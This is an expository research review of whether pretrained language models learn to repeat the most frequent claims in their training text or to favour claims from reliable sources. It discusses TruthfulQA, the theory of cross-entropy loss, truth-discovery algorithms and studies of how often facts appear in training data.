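# Claim frequency versus source reliability in what pretrained language models come to assert

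## Counting claims or judging sources

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. The writers contradict one another. Many believe, for example, that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, and repeat it on forums and in comment threads, while a few medical reference works deny it. Suppose a collection contains ninety forum posts that make the claim and ten reference entries that contradict it. If someone asks a model trained on all hundred documents whether the claim is true, without indicating where the answer should come from, the model might give the more common answer or the one from the sources that are usually right.

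In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and several other models on 817 questions about which some people hold false beliefs. Asked about cracking knuckles, GPT-3 replied that "you may develop arthritis". The paper calls such replies imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that have a high probability in the text the model learned from. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. These results suggest that GPT-3 may have been counting claims, but they do not show it. Lin and colleagues chose questions by what some people believe, not by how many documents make each claim. In assembling 437 of the questions, they also discarded candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

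Some false answers do not come from conflicting sources. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 replied 14812 (the product is 152,643), an answer it had not learned from web pages repeating that figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to answer at least a fifth of birthday questions incorrectly. The question of frequency versus reliability applies only to claims for which the training text contains both the true answer and a false one.

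### Base models, assistants and what "assert" means

Pretraining is the first phase of building a language model. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. No label marks a sentence as true. The resulting model is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting well on a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding multiplication, and predicting well on a forum thread requires modeling the people in it, including their goals and writing habits. Those people include some who make false claims about knuckles.

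Most people use assistant models, which are base models that have been trained further. In this post-training, developers reward helpful and accurate replies in dialogues and discourage bad ones. An assistant's correct answer about arthritis may therefore result from post-training, so base models give clearer evidence of what text prediction does by itself.

Post-trained models do keep some of the base model's internal structure, though. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the pattern of internal activity that separates true from false statements in a base model and used it to alter the activity of the post-trained versions. This flipped their true-or-false judgments about as well as using the pattern taken from those versions themselves. Similarly, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that pushing two base models towards the internal pattern typical of an assistant made them write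 more like helpful people, so the assistant seems to get much of its character from people in the pretraining text.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and must be open to sanction from those it deals with. On their account, purely pretrained models don't meet the first condition. The 2024 paper *Chatting with Bots* puts chatbots in an intermediate class of "proto-assertors". The question about sources needs only a thin sense of "assert", in which a model asserts whichever answer its probabilities favour.

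Researchers can measure which claim a model favors in several ways, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a model gives the arthritis answer a probability of 60% and the correct answer 40%. If the experimenter looks only at the most probable answer, the model is wrong every time. If the model instead generates answers at random according to its probabilities, it is wrong about six times in ten. A direct comparison of the two claims shows that the correct one has 40% of the probability. Lin and colleagues used two of these measures. Their main test took the most likely token at each step, and a multiple-choice version calculated the true answers' share of the total probability of all the listed answers. A measure that keeps only the top answer gives the same result for a narrow lead as for a large one, so it cannot show whether a model has reproduced a 60–40 split or strongly favors one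 claim.

Direct comparison can also mislead, as Krestnikov (2026) explains in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Suppose the correct answer makes up half of the text and five different wrong answers make up a tenth each. A model that only reproduces these proportions gives the correct answer five times the probability of any single wrong one, so the correct answer wins every one-against-one comparison and the model appears to prefer the truth. Krestnikov's remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers before comparing, which puts such a model at exactly 50%. In the one condition that allowed an exact check, one-against-one comparison had overstated the preference for correct answers three- to fourfold.

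### Three things a model might do

Claim frequency is the number of times a claim appears in the training text, including copies and paraphrases. The simplest possibility is frequency matching, in which a model gives each competing claim a probability proportional to its frequency. On the knuckle-cracking question, it would give 90% to arthritis and 10% to the correct answer. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes something close to this as the classic view of language models, in which the most frequent statement is the most likely output whether or not it is true.

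A model could also learn who says what, and it can then imitate each source without favouring any of them. We call this source imitation. Text is full of source cues, which are hints about who wrote it, such as a web address, an attribution, a style or spelling mistakes. Joshi and colleagues contrast the CDC, the American public health agency, which says that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, with the conspiracy site InfoWars, which says that contaminants in the vaccines can trigger cancer. A model that has learned to write like both can continue text from either, giving the medical answer after the opening of an encyclopedia entry and the folk answer after a chatty post.

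When a prompt gives no cue about which source should answer, the source imitator spreads its probability over the sources that might have written the reply. If nine in ten documents on the subject come from forums, the correct answer gets 10%, the same figure that plain counting gives. A model may therefore encode precisely which writers say what, and even which of them tend to be right, and still assert the majority's error when the prompt doesn't specify a writer.

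In truthful-source inference, the model works out from the data which sources are reliable and favours their claims even under a neutral prompt. A source's reliability is the share of its claims that are true. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues would account for part of this process. They propose that models group together sources that tend to be truthful, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, by shared features such as formal style and agreement on certain facts. But under this hypothesis the model infers the group from the context and writes accordingly, so it is still imitating, though it imitates a group instead of a single source. Showing that models favour the truthful group by default would require further evidence.

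Database researchers have built explicit methods for this inference, which they call truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with three sources that give birthplaces for six politicians. Two sources say Barack Obama was born in Kenya and one says Hawaii, so a majority vote returns Kenya. For four of the other five politicians, at least two sources agree, which gives a rough record for each source. The source that says Hawaii sides with the majority on all four, while one of the Kenya sources does so on three and the other on one. A method that gives enough extra weight to the source with the best record returns Hawaii. In practice, such methods estimate the facts from the weighted sources, re-estimate the weights from those facts, and repeat until the results stop changing.

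Truth discovery starts from a table that names the source of every claim, and most of its methods assume that each source makes only one claim on each matter. Pretraining data meets neither condition, since the same forum post may appear hundreds of times and the model must infer authorship from cues. Nobody programs the truth-discovery loop into a language model, so if a model ends up weighing sources, it does so because that helped to predict text.

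### Why ordinary text hides the difference

On most subjects, all three behaviours lead to the same answer. More people write that Paris is the capital of France than name any other city, and reliable sources agree, so a model that counts claims and a model that gives more weight to encyclopedias will both get this right. *Truthful AI* (2021) observed that language modelling yields systems that are "*somewhat* truthful by default", and frequency alone might account for that.

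Developers strengthen the overlap between claim frequency and source reliability when they filter out web pages that look low-quality. They may also show the model good sources more often, which is called quality weighting. GPT-3, for instance, was trained partly on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When a model then repeats an encyclopedia's claim instead of a conflicting one, it may only be reflecting how often each claim appeared in training data that developers had already tilted toward the encyclopedia.

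Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, warn that natural text confounds truth with stylistic cues, topic and frequency, and they built an artificial data set to avoid these confounds. Even in that data set, the "true" answer for a given subject is the one that appears most often. This suits their purpose of finding out how a model comes to represent truth at all, but a model that does well on such data may still be following the majority.

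*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) defines a reliable source differently, as one whose statements agree with other data in the training set. Some definition of this kind is hard to avoid, because a model has only text to judge by. Under this definition, a source can still have a good record in general and be outnumbered on a particular claim.

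Neutral prompts are harder to find than the definition suggests. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, and recorded its internal activity before it began to answer. A simple classifier could use this activity to predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of about 65%. They suspect that the style of a question, or a false assumption in it, points to a kind of speaker. Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-3 became more or less truthful depending on the instructions that came before the question. A model that gives a true answer to an exam-like question may therefore be imitating people who write exam answers.

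### A test that separates them

The behaviours give different results when a reliable minority of sources contradicts an unreliable majority on the same claim. The knuckle example is such a case, provided that the reference works have been more accurate than the forums on other subjects and that all ninety posts make the same false claim. A model trained on those hundred documents would assign the correct answer roughly the following probabilities under each of the three behaviours.

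| Behaviour | Neutral prompt | Prompt in the style of a reference work | Prompt in the style of a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Source imitation | 10% | near 100% | near 0% |
| Truthful-source inference | well above 10% | near 100% | low, or higher if reliability outweighs the cue |

The neutral column is the most informative. A result of 30% there would be evidence that the model weighs sources to some extent, although its most probable answer would still be false. A result above 50% would mean that reliability had outweighed frequency.

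A minority claim can also gain probability for reasons unrelated to its source, so one more control is needed. The claim may be easier to predict or fit better with other things in the text, or the model may assign higher probability to formal prose. Joshi and colleagues concede a related limitation of their artificial data, in which true and false answers were equally hard to compute, which may not hold for real text. Researchers can control for these factors by training a second model on the same hundred documents about knuckles but reversing the sources' records everywhere else, so that the forums are usually right and the reference works usually wrong. This leaves the counts and style on the disputed claim unchanged. If the probability of the minority's answer falls, reliability was responsible for the difference.

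### What hangs on the answer

*AI Deception* (2023) warns that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. If models match frequencies, better prediction will not close that gap on contested claims, since a larger model would only reproduce the proportions of the text more exactly. *Truthful AI* expected scale to correct GPT-3's arithmetic mistakes, but not the misconceptions it had learned from people. Under frequency matching, anyone able to publish enough copies of a claim could shift what models say, and truthfulness would have to come from the developer's choice of text or from post-training. If models instead use truthful-source inference, a small body of careful writing could outweigh a large body of careless writing, and text prediction would by itself push a model some way towards the truth.

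The answer may also depend on when in pretraining a model is tested. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, examined copies of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points during pretraining. In one test, they showed each copy some obviously true and obviously false statements, correctly labelled, then asked it to judge claims where first impressions mislead, such as the true statement that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between judging by what is true and judging by what sounds true, even late in training, so their performance did not improve steadily. Wen and colleagues did not control how often each claim appeared in the training text or who made it, so their test cannot distinguish between the three behaviours. But the switching is a reason to distrust any conclusion based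 on a single saved copy of a model.

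## What next-word prediction rewards in theory

Pretraining scores a base model only on the probability it assigned to each token before seeing it. This scoring rule is enough to work out what a perfect predictor would do with a disputed claim.

The score is the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives the next token a probability of q, its loss on that token is −ln q, which is about 0.11 when q is 90% and 2.3 when q is 10%. Training tries to make the average loss as small as possible. Take the ninety forum posts and ten reference entries on knuckle-cracking, and suppose that all of them open with the same question and then answer it. A model that gives the arthritis answer a probability of q has an average loss of

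0.9 × (−ln q) + 0.1 × (−ln(1 − q)).

The loss is 0.33 if q is 90%, 0.47 if q is 99% and 0.69 if q is 50%. A model that put 90% probability on the medically correct answer would have a loss of 2.08, over six times that of a model that matched the frequencies.

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) splits the next-word prediction loss into two parts, the entropy of the text and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text and the model. Entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's own, and it is zero only when they match. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) therefore states as a proposition that the loss has a single minimum, at the true conditional distribution of the next word given the context.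 "True" here means true to the text, so if 90% of the continuations contain the same falsehood, the true distribution gives that falsehood a probability of 90%.

Training pushes real models toward this minimum, but they only approach it. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), reaching it would require enough training data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimization. Saunshi and colleagues do not expect practical models to reach it. They also prove that if a model's internal vectors have fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has words, as is usual, even perfect training guarantees only a partial match.

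### Mixing the sources

Real forums and encyclopedias are not unanimous. Suppose that forums account for 90% of the mentions of some question and give the false answer 80% of the time, while encyclopedias account for the other 10% and give it 5% of the time. A perfect predictor then works with a weighted average:

p(claim | context) = sum over sources of p(source | context) × p(claim | source).

The first factor is the probability, given the text so far, that a particular source is writing. The second is how often that source makes the claim. The formula assumes that once you know the source, the rest of the context doesn't change the probability of the claim.

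A neutral prompt leaves the probabilities of the two sources at 90% and 10%, so the false claim gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5%. Frequency matching gives the same figure, because 72.5% is the false claim's share of the text. If the prompt could only have come from an encyclopedia, the probability falls to 5%.

Weaker cues have intermediate effects. If the prompt contains a formal phrase that is ten times as common in encyclopedias as in forums, the probability that the text comes from an encyclopedia rises from 10% to 53%, and the probability of the false claim drops to 41%. A developer could get a similar result under a neutral prompt by showing the model each encyclopedia entry nine times during training, which makes the two sources equally common and puts the probability of the false claim at 42.5%. Both changes make the model more likely to repeat claims from encyclopedias,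 whether those claims are true or false.

A model's own output also becomes part of the context. Suppose the model samples its answers from these probabilities. If its first answer is false, the probability that the text comes from a forum is then over 99%, and the model will get the next question of the same kind wrong 79% of the time. If its first answer is true, it will get the next one wrong 54% of the time. A run of true answers can therefore come from imitation alone.

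Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, created a small artificial encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles has one author, who is not identified, and lists ten propositions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict these articles and then had it write new ones. Without prompting, the three types of author accounted for 31%, 33% and 36% of the output, close to their shares of the training text. But the network also encoded the author's type, which a simple classifier could identify from its internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. No type of author was more reliable than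 the others, so the experiment leaves open whether a network would come to favour a reliable one.

### How a truth-seeker would weigh the same sources

Someone who wants to know the truth should take each source's reliability into account. Suppose eleven independent sources answer a yes-or-no question. Nine, each right 60% of the time, say yes. The other two, each right 95% of the time, say no. Counting every source equally gives 82% for yes.

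By Bayes' rule, a statement from a source of reliability r multiplies the odds of what it asserts by r/(1 − r), which is 1.5 for a source at 60% and 19 for a source at 95%. The nine sources at 60% together multiply the odds of yes by 1.5⁹, or about 38, and the two at 95% multiply the odds of no by 19², or 361. The odds are 361 to 38 in favour of no, a probability of about 90%. It would take fifteen sources at 60% to outweigh the two at 95%. Equivalently, each source adds log(r/(1 − r)) to the log-odds of its claim.

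In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors. The proof requires known reliabilities, independent sources and two answers that are equally likely at the outset. Under the rule, a source that is right half the time gets zero weight, and one that is right less often gets negative weight. Li and colleagues mention a method that exploits this, so only a source that guesses at random is useless to it. A reader who knew that forums get a certain kind of question wrong 80% of the time would count a forum's support for a claim of that kind as evidence against it.

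The 90% figure also depends on the question having only two possible answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derive a weight of ln(nr/(1 − r)) for a question with n equally likely wrong answers. With two wrong answers instead of one, the nine sources beat the two by about fourteen to one, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Counting therefore works well when people make different errors, but badly on folk myths, where most people who are wrong are wrong in the same way.

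Reliabilities are also hard to know. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, r − ½, for a reader who has seen only a few of each source's past answers and must estimate r from them. Under this rule, the nine 60% sources score 9 × 0.1 and the two 95% sources score 2 × 0.45, so they tie. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers a judge who rates experts against the judge's own fallible opinions. If the judge is right with probability j, an expert of reliability r appears to have reliability jr + (1 − j)(1 − r). To a judge who is right 70% of the time, the 95% sources appear 68% reliable and the 60% sources 54%. With those estimates in the voting rule, the probability that the minority's claim is true falls from 90% to 52%.

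If the nine sources all copied one page, they count as a single statement with 60% reliability, and the probability of the minority's claim rises to 99.6%. A reader who missed the copying would still put it at 90%, which does little harm here. With twenty copies instead of nine, the same reader would wrongly favor the copied claim by about nine to one. False reports do spread through copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

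Next-word prediction rewards learning a copied claim as much as an independent one, because each copy is more text to predict. If nine of eleven documents answer yes to a question, the loss is lowest when the model gives yes a probability of 82%, whether nine people reached that view separately or one person's page was copied across the web.

### Estimating reliability and truth together

The voting rule requires each source's reliability, which truth-discovery algorithms estimate from the claims themselves. Yin and colleagues introduced an early one, TruthFinder, in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007). It starts by giving every website the same trust, say 80%, then scores each claim by the probability that at least one of the sites making it is right. A claim from one site scores 80%, and a claim from two sites scores 96%, since the claim is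 wrong only if both sites are (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). Each site's new trust is the average score of its claims, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the numbers settle. A site gains trust if other sites share its claims and stays at 80% if none do. The score doesn't account for sites that contradict a claim, so two incompatible claims can both score above 90%, and TruthFinder includes a dampening factor to lower the scores.

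At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, ran a more careful version on the web. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Sixteen extraction programs turn web pages into simple statements, such as that Barack Obama's nationality is American.
2. Every source starts with an assumed accuracy of 80%.
3. For each fact, Bayes' rule combines all the statements, including the contradictory ones, into a probability for each possible value.
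4. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of the facts it states.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the estimates settle.

The method also estimates how often each extraction program misreads a page, so that a site does not lose trust because of a program's errors. It scored 5.6 million websites using 2.8 billion statements. The team checked 100 of the high-scoring sites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Fifteen gossip sites all scored in the bottom half, although fourteen of them were in the top 15% for PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Forums often scored low too. On Yahoo's question site, for example, one user answered that the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand. Ordinary web text therefore contains enough information to tell many good sources from bad ones, at least on simple facts.

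However, all of this depends on agreement among sources. A source counts as reliable if its claims are probably true, and its claims count as probably true if reliable sources make them. On yes-or-no questions, exactly the same pattern of agreement would appear if the sources were 80% accurate or if they were 20% accurate and every accepted answer were wrong. Starting every source at 80% assumes the first case. Li and colleagues warn that equal starting weights make the result depend on the majority, which is a poor guide when most sources are bad. In one task they cite, 62% of the correct responses came from only one or two of eighteen systems.

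Outside information helps. When the Google team set the starting accuracies by comparing sources with Freebase, a database of facts, the average squared error of the method's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But Freebase also supplied many of the answers used in scoring, so this comparison may overstate the improvement.

Colluding or copying sources can exploit the circularity. *Integrating Conflicting Data* gives an example in which five sites list the employers of five computer scientists. One site is entirely correct. Another has three errors, and two more copy from it and add some errors of their own. Choosing the most frequently listed employer gives the wrong answer for three of the five scientists. Weighting sites by their estimated accuracy does worse, because the copied site agrees with its copiers and is therefore rated as accurate and given more weight. TruthFinder, which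 weights sites this way, accepts everything the copied site lists.

The paper's remedy is to look for shared mistakes. Two careful sites will agree on many true facts without any copying, but they will seldom pick the same wrong answer. Suppose independent sites are wrong a fifth of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. By the paper's formulas, each true answer that two sites share multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, and each shared false answer multiplies them by 40. In every round, the algorithm re-estimates which sites copy, how accurate each site is, and which answers are true. In the example, it gets all five employers right by the fourth round, and by the eleventh it estimates the correct site's accuracy at 97% and the copied site's at 40%.

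Detecting copies is harder on the real web, and the Google team described it as an open problem for billions of sources. Li and colleagues point out that shared errors don't help detect copying when sites copy from a good source. A popular myth also produces shared errors among people who never copied each other's pages, so it can look like independent confirmation. Fang (2017), in *SmartMTD*, models relations between sources partly to catch malicious agreement, but the method still has to infer bad faith from the same pattern of claims. A language model that learned to judge sources from its training text would face the same problem.

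### When prediction would pay for reliability estimates

The cross-entropy loss contains no term for reliability. A model has reason to estimate it only where that helps to predict text.

Next-word prediction rewards working out whether a claim is true to the extent that later text depends on its truth. Suppose a document contains nine social-media posts saying that a bridge is open and two engineers' bulletins saying that it is closed, with the same reliabilities as before. If an official report comes next, and such reports are always right, the best prediction gives "closed" a probability of 90%. That is also the probability that the bridge is closed, so the loss rewards the model for working it out. If the next text is instead another independent post with 60% reliability, the best prediction for "closed" is 58%. If it is a copy of one of the nine posts, the probability of "closed" is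 close to zero.

Much of what people write depends on what is true. A closed bridge leads to detour notices, repair contracts and complaints about traffic, and a model that has correctly judged bulletins about the closure will predict all of these better. Whether knuckle-cracking leads to arthritis affects far less text, mostly a few clinical studies and articles about them, so training should put only weak pressure on a model to get it right.

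A coherent falsehood, meaning a set of false claims that follow one consistent rule or story, can help a model predict its believers' writing as much as the truth helps it predict everyone else's. Andreas imagines a model continuing a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To do this well, the model must predict what else a person with that belief would think.

Limited capacity also favors learning which sources are reliable, because a model cannot memorize every statement by every source. Take a large set of yes-or-no questions that the same eleven sources answer in separate documents, and suppose that the text identifies the source of each statement. A model that has stored nothing about a question has a loss of one bit per statement, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. Storing the correct answer takes one bit. If the model has also learned each source's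 reliability, this reduces the loss by 0.71 bits on each statement from a source that is right 95% of the time, but by only 0.03 bits on each statement from a source that is right 60% of the time. The total reduction over the eleven statements is about 1.7 bits, compared with about 1.1 if the model instead stores the answer given by one of the weak sources. A model with limited capacity therefore does better to learn which sources track a common answer, and to store that answer.

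The advantage reverses if the nine weak sources copy one another. A single stored bit then predicts all nine and saves about nine bits, so their shared answer is much more useful to remember, whether or not it is true. A real network does not store facts in separate bits, so these calculations show only the direction of the incentive.

Krestnikov starts from a similar argument about compression. A model has to memorize random errors one by one, but it can store a coherent false system as the rule that generates it. Limited capacity should therefore favour the truth over random errors, but not over a false rule that is as simple as the true one. Krestnikov tested this idea by varying the complexity of the false rule. Each arithmetic problem appeared once with the correct answer and once with an answer from the false rule, which needed a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. If models disfavour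 falsehoods because they take more storage, the correct answers should have gained probability as the table grew. In the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), their share was 56% with one stored number and 51% with 64. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they have measured.

Even a model that has learned which sources are reliable, for either reason, may not answer as those sources would. In the example with forums and encyclopedias, its loss under a neutral prompt is still lowest when it assigns the false claim a probability of 72.5%, and information about the forums' error rate only helps it reproduce their errors.

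This argument has a gap, because Saunshi and colleagues' proposition covers only contexts that occur in the text distribution. If a question takes a form that no document uses, the loss does not determine the answer, which depends instead on how the network generalizes. One network might store the correct answer, represent each source's errors as departures from it, and give the correct answer when no source cue is present. Another might give the answer that the most common kind of writer would give. Both could have the same loss on every training document.

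## How often a fact appears and whether models know it

Some developers publish the text their models learned from, so researchers can count how often a fact appears there and check whether the model knows it. Most of these studies concern undisputed facts, such as the birthplaces of poets. Frequency matching, source imitation and truthful-source inference all predict that a model is more likely to know a fact it has read more often, so a rise in accuracy with frequency doesn't distinguish between them. The studies can still show how strongly frequency matters and roughly how many times a fact must appear for a model to know it.

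### Counting the documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched trivia questions to the documents from which a model could have learned the answers. They ran an entity linker, a program that identifies the people, places and things in a text, over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

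The count of relevant documents is rough. When the team read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had around ten thousand.

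Models' difficulty with rare facts seems to come from recalling them, not from understanding the questions. To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues tested people who could read the relevant background text. These people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. Models given the right Wikipedia paragraph along with the question showed the same pattern.

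To test cause and effect directly, the team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

This experiment shows that the documents mattered, but it removed all of them at once, regardless of source. To learn about reliability, the team would have had to delete only the reference works in one run and only the forum posts in another, on questions where the two disagree. Their count also does not measure what a document asserts. In the knuckle-cracking example, all hundred documents mention both knuckle-cracking and arthritis, so the count would be one hundred whether ninety support the myth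 or none do.

Trivia questions would be a poor place to look for disagreements between claim frequency and source reliability, because the facts that appear often on the web are mostly the ones that appear often in an encyclopedia. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections. The ranking from Wikipedia alone correlated at 0.87 to 0.91 with the rankings from the four larger collections.

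### How a fact builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked learning step by step, which counting documents after training cannot do. They took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and resumed pretraining with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, mixed into the normal text. They inserted either the same passage ten times, once every 100 training steps, or ten paraphrases at the same intervals. After every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the key phrases.

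The probability jumped after each reading and then sank until the next one. The gains accumulated because each reading added more than the model had lost since the last. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. On the team's fitted curve, a model loses as much of its gain between the 10th and 100th steps after a reading as between the 100th and 1,000th.

Exact copies produced larger jumps in probability than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and by the end of the run both had raised it by similar amounts. So for isolated facts, it seems reasonable to count copies and paraphrases together, as the definition of claim frequency does.

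Chang and colleagues infer a learnability threshold from their forgetting curves, though they did not observe it directly. If the gap between two exposures to a fact is too long, the gain from the first disappears before the second, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts. Such a threshold, if it exists, could push a model beyond frequency matching. If the ninety forum posts and ten reference entries are spread evenly through training, the gaps between the reference entries are nine times as long as those between the posts. If the threshold falls between these two gap lengths, gains on the myth accumulate while gains on the correction keep fading, so the model could end up giving the myth more than 90%. The experiment did not test such a case, because its training text did not contradict the invented facts.

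A newer experiment, Lu and Zhang's *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), measured how many times a model must read a fact to learn it. They trained small models from scratch on web text into which they had inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people. Some people appeared in one biography, others in two, four, eight and so on up to 256. The names and details were random, so the frequently mentioned people were not inherently easier to learn about than the rest, as they might be in counts of real facts.

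The models rarely learned details that they had read eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 readings. These figures come from a network with about 42 million parameters and would not apply to a large one, because Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each reading than one with 1 billion. When Lu and Zhang switched to lower-precision 4-bit arithmetic in training, the models needed about one and a half times as many readings to reach the same recall, although their loss on ordinary text rose by only 2%.

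All the biographies of a given person agreed with one another and used the same few sentence templates. The experiment therefore measures the effect of frequency alone, without rival claims or differences between sources.

### Association without assertion

Two names can appear together often without anyone making the claim in question. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with Barack Obama's birthplace. If Chicago is the city mentioned most often alongside Obama in the training text, a model asked where he was born may answer "Chicago" because of that association, regardless of the word "born".

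They tested BERT and related models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. Retraining the models on altered text would have been expensive, so the team estimated causal effects from the existing text. They compared how often a model predicted the name that appears most often with a subject and how often it predicted the runner-up, adjusting for how frequently each pair occurs. Some sentences stated the relation in question. Others used the same names but changed the meaning, for example by saying that a place is "mistakenly believed" to be on a particular continent.

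If a name appeared with the subject more often than any other name did, that raised its chance of being BERT's answer by an estimated 18.5 percentage points. Averaged over 25 separately trained copies of BERT, the effect was about 58 points for capital cities and almost zero for occupations. In one example, the model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

These estimates assume that Elazar and colleagues measured everything that influences both the text and the model's answer, an assumption they call strong and untestable. BERT is also an old and small model, and later ones may handle negation better. Still, the result suggests a problem for any theory of reliable sources, because a reference work has to mention a myth to deny it. If a model mainly learns which words go together, the denial strengthens the same association as the myth does.

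Open training data has since made much larger counts possible. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data for two recent OLMo models for mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. They then paired each name with every other name of the same type and asked the models which of the two was more popular. The correlation between the resulting rankings and the number of mentions was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger.

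Part of that agreement comes from the choice of names. For each type, the team took the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned from a larger sample, so a model could do well just by telling famous names from obscure ones. Among the frequently mentioned names alone, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.51, and among the rarely mentioned ones they were 0.28 and 0.31. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. However, they compare the judgments and the page visits with the number of mentions and don't report how well the judgments match the page visits, so the evidence is indirect.

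Questions about popularity are also unusual because the number of mentions is good evidence for the right answer, whereas on other questions it can mislead. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examined 22 models on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer is often a less famous name than the wrong ones. A preference for famous names then produces errors, and a model may choose a well-known novelist over an obscure one even if it was never trained on a document that credits the wrong author. The paper also notes that on ordinary question sets, popularity is confounded with how hard a question is and how plausible its wrong answers are.

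### When the common answer is false

TruthfulQA comes closer to the question because its false answers are claims that people actually make. Its questions span 38 categories, including health, law and superstition. When Lin and colleagues released the test in 2021, larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

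The scoring exaggerates this pattern because it counts empty replies such as "No comment" as truthful, and small models gave more of them. But larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow empty replies. The form of the questions doesn't seem to cause the pattern. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, and rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores.

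Frequency matching would explain the decline, since a larger model copies the proportions of its training text more closely. Source imitation would explain it equally well if the models treated the questions as neutral prompts. Lin and colleagues expected little improvement from making GPT-3 five times larger.

The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that scores now seemed to rise with size even among base models. It also introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance. Base models still scored well below assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from post-training.

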